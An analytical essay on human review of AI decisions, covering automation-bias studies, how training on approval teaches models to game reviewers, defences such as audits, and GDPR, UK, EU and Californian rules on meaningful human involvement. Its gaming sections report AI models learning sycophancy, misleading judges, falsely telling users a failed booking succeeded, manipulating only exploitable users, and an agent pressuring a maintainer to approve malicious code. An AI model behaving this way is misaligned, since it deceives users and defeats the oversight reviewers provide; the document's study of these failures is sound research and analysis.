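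Giving reviewers an AI's written reasons, which they can check for flaws, does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business School study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and written reasons for it. The reasons made evaluators more likely to agree with the AI. Judged against in-depth expert evaluations, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but those who saw reasons did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the promising entries.

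Evaluators in that study had to work through many entries quickly, and a fluent explanation can be easier to accept than to check. Reasons may be more useful when each points to something the reviewer can verify in seconds, such as a figure on a particular page.

### Rejecting correct advice

Radiologists sometimes give the AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

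The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. The standard rule for combining independent evidence is

final odds = starting odds × strength of own evidence × strength of the AI's evidence.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist thinks the image is 4 times as likely with the condition as without it, and the AI's reading is 9 times as likely. The final odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who makes the first mistake, underweighting the AI, might treat its reading as only 3 times as likely and arrive at about 57%.

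The second mistake is treating the AI's reading as independent. The radiologist and the AI looked at the same image, so part of what the AI reports is evidence the radiologist has already counted. If the AI's reading adds only a factor of 3 to what the radiologist knows, 57% is the right answer and 80% is too high. The two mistakes cancel out in this example, but they won't in general. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

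In a later trial, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasound scans with and without AI, looking for a dangerously narrowed valve. One had low accuracy and did not improve with AI, which the researchers attributed to resistance to changing old reporting habits. The other four detected 77.8% of severe cases without AI and about 5.5 percentage points more with it, and they read the scans faster with AI. But the researchers excluded the fifth cardiologist only after seeing the results. Leaving out the reader who benefited least probably makes the AI look more helpful than it was.

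### Judges and risk scores

In some American courts, judges deciding on bail see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, along with a recommendation they can override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who differed in how readily they released people.

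In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. These successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

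*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to the human judge. In a Wisconsin county, the judge saw a risk score before deciding on cash bail in a randomly selected set of cases. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the decisions, but following the score alone would have made them worse. The two studies used different algorithms in different courts, so they don't contradict each other. Whether a court should discourage overrides depends on how good its algorithm is and on what information its judges have that the algorithm lacks.

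### People and AI combined

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

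People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse in tasks where people chose between options than in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Most review involves choosing between options, since a reviewer mainly approves or rejects.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to overrule correctly. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated and each case has two possible answers. They will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the AI will be right in 18 of these and the reviewer in 8. A reviewer who always follows the AI will be right in 90 cases. To do better, the reviewer has to overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly.

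The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved AI agents or recent language models. Later results mostly fit the pattern. The physicians in the heart-sound study appear to have started out less accurate than the AI, as do the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who were given the better AI. The Wisconsin judge did better than the risk score, and seeing it did not significantly worsen the judge's decisions.

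Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. A hospital may not know in advance whether its radiologists or its AI will be more accurate on its patients, and it may be unable to use the AI alone. Comparing its radiologists with and without AI is more useful to that hospital, and in comparisons of that kind the average result clearly favored using AI.

### Which error dominates

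Much depends on how often the AI is wrong, because a reviewer can wrongly approve only bad outputs and wrongly reject only good ones. With *e* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate, wrongful rejections outnumber missed errors when

*e* < *f* / (*f* + 1 − *d*).

In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists overruled correct suggestions 17.7% of the time by giving a different rating. The table shows how many mistakes of each kind they and their inexperienced colleagues would make per 100 mammograms if they responded to suggestions as they did in the experiment.

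| Radiologists | Share of suggestions that are wrong | Mistakes after a wrong suggestion | Mistakes after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 30% | 24 | 14 |
| Inexperienced | 5% | 4 | 19 |
| Very experienced | 30% | 16 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 5% | 3 | 17 |

In the experiment, where the AI was wrong 30% of the time, most of the radiologists' mistakes came after wrong suggestions, but with a better AI most would come after correct ones. For very experienced radiologists, the two kinds of mistake would be equally common at an AI error rate of about 25%. Radiologists would probably trust a better AI more, though, so they would wrongly reject fewer of its suggestions and miss more of its errors. Some of the disagreements may also have been between neighbouring ratings that mattered little to the patient, whereas a missed cancer matters a great deal. Still, an experiment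 with many planted errors can make excessive trust look like the main problem, even if the same people's mistakes in ordinary work would mostly be rejections of correct suggestions.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* discusses a study by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons judged language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh. The same caution applies here, because these are shares of all ratings. If the models had given fewer bad answers, the surgeons would have had fewer chances to be too generous.

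Jovchevski and colleagues, summarising a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias increases when a system recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the person's analysis. People also defer more easily when they have no view of their own, which was probably true of many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial. A radiologist who has already read the image, or a judge who has just questioned the defendant, has a view to compare with the AI's answer, which makes it easier both to correct the AI and to overrule it wrongly.

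People who see an AI make mistakes may go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it clearly does better than they do. But people have to notice the mistakes first, and most physicians in the heart-sound study didn't report that the AI had got worse. A reviewer may therefore stop trusting a good AI after one obvious mistake and keep trusting a poor one whose mistakes look plausible.

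Reviewers also have reason to prefer the mistake that is less likely to get them blamed. Doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), so a doctor who fears this has a reason to accept a reading they doubt. A judge's incentives depend on what the score recommends. If a judge releases someone rated dangerous and that person commits a crime, the mistake may be in the news, but if the judge detains someone rated safe, nobody will ever know whether the score was right.

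## How reviewers can be gamed

Gaming a reviewer means shaping or selecting outputs to win approval without making them better. It requires two conditions. First, the verdict must depend partly on something other than quality, such as how confident an answer sounds, so that someone who knows this can partly predict the verdict. Second, a person or process must select for approval, as when training rewards approved answers or a manager keeps whichever approval screen produces the fewest rejections.

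A recruiter who favours long summaries of applicants is biased, but nobody is gaming the recruiter if the software writes summaries of the same length whatever the recruiter prefers. A firm that trains a coding agent on a thorough set of tests is not gaming reviewers either, because it selects outputs for quality, as far as the tests measure it.

### Selection without intent

Training can teach an AI system to game its reviewers even if nobody intends it. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to write loan summaries. Half sound confident and half sound hesitant, but both kinds are equally accurate. The reviewer approves 80% of the confident ones and 60% of the hesitant ones. If the bank trains the system to write like the approved summaries, 57% of the next batch will sound confident. After ten such rounds, the share will be about 95%. The approval rate will have risen from 70% to 79%, although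 the summaries are no more accurate than before.

In each round, the share of outputs with the favoured trait changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₀) / *w*,

where *p* is the share before the round, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the average weights that selection gives to outputs with and without the trait, and *w* is the average weight of all outputs. In the example the weights are the approval rates, so the first change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 7 percentage points.

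Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's preferences, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A reward model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. The weight of an answer grows exponentially with its score, so a few answers with very high scores can spread a trait that raters dislike on average. But a trait that the model never shows can't spread, because *p* is zero.

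The researchers applied this to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges a correct one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models, which predict human approval. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

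Agents sometimes seek approval more directly. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but a human reviewer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

### A higher approval rate and more bad outputs

Suppose that 10% of outputs are bad, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Selecting outputs for approval then raises those approval rates to 95% and 60%, but 10% of outputs are still bad.

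| Per 1,000 outputs | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 810 | 855 |
| Bad outputs approved | 20 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 83% | 91.5% |
| Bad share of approved outputs | 2.4% | 6.6% |

A manager who sees only the approval rate will think the AI has improved, but three times as many bad outputs now take effect. To bring the share of approved outputs that are bad back to 2.4%, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 10% to under 4%.

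Bad outputs have become harder to tell from good ones, so the reviewer's sensitivity (*d′*) falls from about 2.1 to 1.4 even if they work as hard as before. Greater leniency alone would not explain this drop.

Selection also has a benefit here, because 45 more good outputs are approved, along with 40 more bad ones. The change is harmful overall if approving a bad output is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which is probably true of most work that a company chooses to review.

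### Steering people in simple tasks

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs that steer people's choices. They trained one neural network to imitate people's choices in a task and another to steer the imitator, then tested the steering network on new people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which could hide a small reward. A program designed to steer them toward one square controlled when each square would hold a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People still chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

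Another task was closer to looking for rare errors. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The program could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about each person's responses. Its ordering raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7.

Steering worked much less well when the program had a poor model of the person. A program designed to steer a standard learning algorithm got a simulated human to choose the target square 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the program trained on human data. The same methods can also make outcomes fairer. In a game about trusting a partner with money, one program learned to maximise its own earnings, while another learned to make the two players' earnings more equal.

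The people choosing between squares could learn about them only from feedback that the program controlled. A reviewer who can open the original loan file is in a much better position. A reviewer who sees only what the AI displays is closer to their position, although judging a loan is very different from guessing where a reward is.

### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on gaming by language models, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to win approval for answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. In all three versions of the experiment, approval rose but correctness hardly changed.

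| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming models for passing each problem's two simplest tests, rather than training them on human verdicts. They did this because a pilot study had found that people judged programs mainly by writing a few simple tests of their own.

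Carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before. After training, the wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and the wrong programs passed the judges' own tests more often.

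A later attempt to build on this work found serious problems in its code, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and the reward models didn't see the stories at all. Training could therefore do little to favor correct answers over ones that only sounded right.

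The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full stories and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the reward. They didn't rerun the other two versions or the tests with human judges. The programming version had a milder form of the same fault, since the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

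In a reply included in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a version of the critique, the original researchers said that such cuts are common in training software. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. That fairly describes many reviewers, but the original paper presented its setup as ordinary training practice and didn't mention the cuts.

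The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such a model. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

Two studies from 2025 found a tension between approval and honesty. In one, *Machine Bullshit*, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after training on feedback, a 48% increase. In a test about selling products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

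El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one form of this training, the Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version. Human participants also preferred the trained version's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% relative increase but only about one extra pitch in 300.

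The same training raised the share of social media posts with disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but lowered it from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama, even though both models became more popular with the simulated users. Selecting for approval therefore doesn't always make outputs less honest. The effect depends on which traits go with approval in the outputs a model already produces.

### What users rate highly

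Users' ratings are cheap and plentiful, which makes them attractive to train on, but users can rate only what they notice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

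Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because its test results were positive, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. The overall scores did not reflect what these few careful reviewers had noticed.

Anthropic later looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with its own assistant, Claude (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Some conversations had moderate or severe potential to lead people to false beliefs, or to value judgements or actions that weren't really their own. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

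Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. Ratings were above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A thumbs-up may therefore be a poor measure of harms that users don't notice.

These results don't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Training on preferences also doesn't necessarily reproduce the pattern. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. Choosing by its scores barely changed the share of such harmful answers.

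Training directly on ratings can do more damage, at least with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a well-behaved model for thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the failure, so they rated the answer well.

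In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when they were just 2% of users. It treated everyone else properly, so a small random check could easily miss the problem. Using another AI to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. A language model played the users, so the experiment shows that training on such ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how many real people would give them.

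### Organisations that game their own reviewers

An employer controls the reviewer's time, tools and instructions, so it can raise the approval rate without changing the AI. This too is gaming if the employer keeps the arrangements that produce more approvals without checking whether the decisions are better, even if managers only want faster service.

Quotas can push reviewers toward approval when rejecting a file takes longer than approving it. Suppose a bank expects a reviewer to finish 100 files in a seven-hour day, and each rejection requires 20 minutes of paperwork. A reviewer who rejects 3 files has 3.6 minutes to read each file, but one who rejects 13 has only 1.6 minutes. The stricter reviewer must either read less carefully or miss the quota. The easiest way to meet the quota is to reject fewer files, even though nobody has told the reviewer to approve bad loans.

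If unread files are approved by default at the end of the day, the bank whose reviewer can properly read only 70 of its 200 daily files will approve 130 that nobody has opened. If unread files are held by default, the bank will have a visible backlog and a reason to hire more reviewers or send fewer files for review.

What the screen shows affects the reviewer's verdict. A screen that hides the original application behind three clicks will probably lead to fewer rejections than one that shows it next to the AI's summary. A design team that tests both and keeps the one with fewer rejections may believe it has made reviewing easier, and it may be right if the fuller screen confused people into rejecting good applications. The team can't tell from the approval rate, but it could find out by comparing how often reviewers reject applications already known to be bad on each screen.

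Companies already exploit customers' predictable errors of judgement for commercial gain, and Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how. It is unclear how often employers do the same to reviewers. They have less motive when the reviewers' mistakes harm the employer, and more when the mistakes harm outsiders, such as patients or rejected job applicants.

### Making a review harder to game

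One defence is to give reviewers information that the AI didn't write. The rerun of the reading experiment offers some support, although its reviewer was a reward model, not a person. When the critics kept their other improvements but shortened the stories again, the model learned to do little better than guess, which suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from the full texts. A loan reviewer also needs the applicant's own documents, because the AI's summary can omit the fact that should lead to a refusal.

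Reviewers need enough time to use the source material as well as access to it. The human judges in the study by Wen and colleagues could see the story, but they had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. It also helps to select directly for quality where it can be measured. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

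Another response is to vary the reviewers, so that a feature that sways one of them doesn't sway them all. The gamed reviewer approves 95% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. If a second reviewer must also approve each output, still approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's, the bad share of approved outputs falls from 6.6% to 1.5%. However, the pair rejects about 130 good outputs per 1,000 reviewed, compared with 45 for the first reviewer alone. If the second reviewer is fooled by the same bad outputs as the first, the extra review achieves almost nothing.

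Shapira and colleagues suggest that companies collect ratings from independent raters instead of the people who wrote the questions. Someone who writes a question may believe the misconception in it, so the researchers conjecture that independent raters would reward agreement less. They haven't tested this, and independent raters could still prefer agreeable answers because those answers seem kinder.

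Variety among reviewers also helps less if the AI can tell who will judge its output, since the model trained by Williams and colleagues adapted its behaviour to the user. An employer can assign reviewers at random and withhold their identities from the AI. It should also keep the second reviewer's verdicts out of training, or the AI will gradually adapt to both reviewers.

Unannounced audits can reveal gaming that has already happened. An auditor takes a random sample of approved outputs and checks them with more time and better information than the reviewer had. In a sample of 200, the auditor would expect to find about 5 bad outputs before selection and 13 after it, a difference large enough to notice in most samples. The audits are unannounced because an organisation that knew the date could relax its quotas for that week.

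An audit of reviewers has to use a sample of the AI's current work. Reviewers might catch 80% of the errors collected before the AI was trained on their approval, but only 40% of the errors it makes now. If the company also trains the AI to pass the audit, the AI can learn to get errors past the auditor too.

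## When the law counts a review as human

Some laws give people extra protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Much of that protection ends once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. An organisation can therefore have a good reason to employ a reviewer even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. The EU turned this into a general right in 1995 and kept it in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them as significantly. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can qualify. Approving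 a coding agent's action, such as deleting a file, usually doesn't, because the decision isn't about a person.

### What a nominal reviewer saves

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a fully automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also disclose that the decision is automated and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". These special duties do not apply when someone is meaningfully involved in the decision, but the general rules of data protection still do, including the duties to treat people fairly and keep their data accurate.

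Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year. Reading each one for six minutes takes 1,000 hours. If software decides instead and 3% of applicants ask for a human review, spending half an hour on each review takes 150 hours, and the employer also pays for the notices. Having someone click "invite" or "reject" every five seconds, following the software's suggestion, takes about 14 hours. That is the cheapest option as long as nobody checks what the reviewer does, but applicants get neither a proper reading nor the safeguards that come with a software decision.

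Classing a decision as human also makes complaints less likely. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision by asking an organisation what data it holds on them. An employer that classes its rejections as human decisions may leave the software's role out of its answer.

The laws differ in how much they reward an organisation for adding a reviewer.

| Law | Machine decides alone | Person meaningfully involved |
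|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Article 22 does not apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards, and with tighter limits for sensitive data | The safeguards do not apply |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Notice, access and usually a right to opt out | The rules do not apply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties apply, including human oversight | The same duties apply |

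### A credit score that decides "in almost all cases"

The GDPR doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so Article 22 still applies to a decision if the reviewer approves every score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the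 actual decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could be left without protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

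The Court did not examine what the bank's staff did with each file. "In almost all cases" describes how often they followed the score, which depends on the score's accuracy as well as their care. If the scores are accurate, a careful loan officer like Anna will follow them nearly as often as Ben does. That matters less for the Court's purpose, which was to get the borrower an explanation from the company that had one, but it makes the judgment a poor guide to whether a particular reviewer is assessing the files.

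*To Score Is to Decide* raises a practical difficulty. The same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another weighs it with other evidence. The credit agency must inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score.

Enforcement has so far dealt with the simpler situation in which no human takes part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 when its software suspected fraud or customers' ratings were low. CNIL, the French authority that had received the drivers' complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch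 DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also disputes that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. If the appeal depends on those reviews, a court may still have to decide the harder question of how much a reviewer must do.

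### The UK's test

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

The UK now allows solely automated decisions in most cases, if the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This weakens the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, because an employer that admits its software decides alone can usually keep using it. The incentive is stronger for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, because a solely automated decision is then unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented or the organisation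 meets other narrow conditions.

The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* applies the same test to law enforcement, but only to decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can. The suspect may not know about the decision, so the officer who reconsiders it may be the main protection against a mistake.

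The statute leaves "meaningful" undefined, but the Information Commissioner's Office has proposed an interpretation. In the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO asks for a reviewer who

- assesses the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome
- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
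- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave decisions about some people without human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

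By this standard, the tutors who sampled an AI assistant's conversations would not have been meaningfully involved in any single answer. The ICO's rule protects each person's claim to individual attention, which is a different aim from reducing the total number of mistakes.

One of the ICO's examples shows how little the criteria may require. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the manager sees only the clock's records, they can't tell whether the employee was late or the clock was faulty, so they would issue a warning as readily in either case. Their involvement still has some value, because they might notice that a warning would be too harsh.

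Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes that the ICO had already advised reviewers not to "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Routine agreement is a reasonable warning sign of automatic approval but, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove it.

The guidance was not yet final in mid-November 2026. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, reports that the ICO published the draft on 31 March and that the consultation closed on 29 May. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. Regulations that took effect in May require the ICO to prepare that code.

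### Is the UK's scope too narrow?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American campaign group, told the ICO that the rules leave a "massive loophole" because an organisation could avoid them by having a person press a button while the system makes every decision that matters.

On paper, the ICO's draft largely resolves this, because someone who only presses a button takes no account of the relevant data. But it is hard for an applicant to prove that this happened, because the employer keeps the records, trains the reviewer and decides what to call the process, while the applicant sees only a rejection. An applicant who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to ask whether the reviewer considered the data.

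EPIC also argues that the right to contest a decision protects people less than it seems to. People have to find the right procedure, collect evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. By then, an employer may have given the job to someone else. This is a reason to favour proper review before a decision over safeguards after it, but it doesn't help an applicant whose employer provides neither.

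Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the UK's laws on AI "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body coordinates regulation. A rejected applicant might have a claim under data protection law, equality law or both, and would have to work out which regulator to approach.

### The EU AI Act and California

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to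 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Companies also can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into parts if the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals. The Act exempts some tools that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

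An employer therefore gains much less under the AI Act by describing its hiring software as "decision support". But Article 14 does less to ensure that people exercise oversight than to require that they be able to. A recruiter who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score without noticing, as most of the estate agents seem to have done with listed prices.

The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on who must take part in such a decision.

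California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test than the GDPR's. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. According to Rijo, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

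The reference to other relevant information suggests that a reviewer who sees only an AI's summary of a loan file wouldn't count, at least where the original documents are relevant. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitates* a human decision, which would have left businesses with less to gain from a nominal reviewer. The regulator dropped that wording from the final version.

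### Managers who read the green applicants

The ICO applied its test to real hiring tools in a report on its work with employers. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* gives the number of employers as more than 30. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* dates the interviews from March 2025 to January 2026.

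The ICO reports in its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review applicants' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people by hand. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers.

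One case study describes a manager whose software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red applicants received solely automated decisions.

The manager has appropriate training, access to the answers and the authority to invite a red applicant, all before the decision takes effect. The review falls short only when the manager does not pay attention to the relevant data, which happens with some applicants but not others. So the same manager, using the same software, can make a human decision about one applicant and approve an automated decision about the next.

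The ICO is right to separate the groups, because an overall detection rate can hide the problem. Suppose the software marks 200 applicants green and 500 red. Of the green applicants, 60 are unsuitable, and the manager rejects 48 of them. Of the red applicants, 25 are suitable, and the manager rejects them all. The manager has corrected 48 of the software's 85 mistakes, an overall detection rate of 56%, but the rate is 80% for green applicants and zero for red ones.

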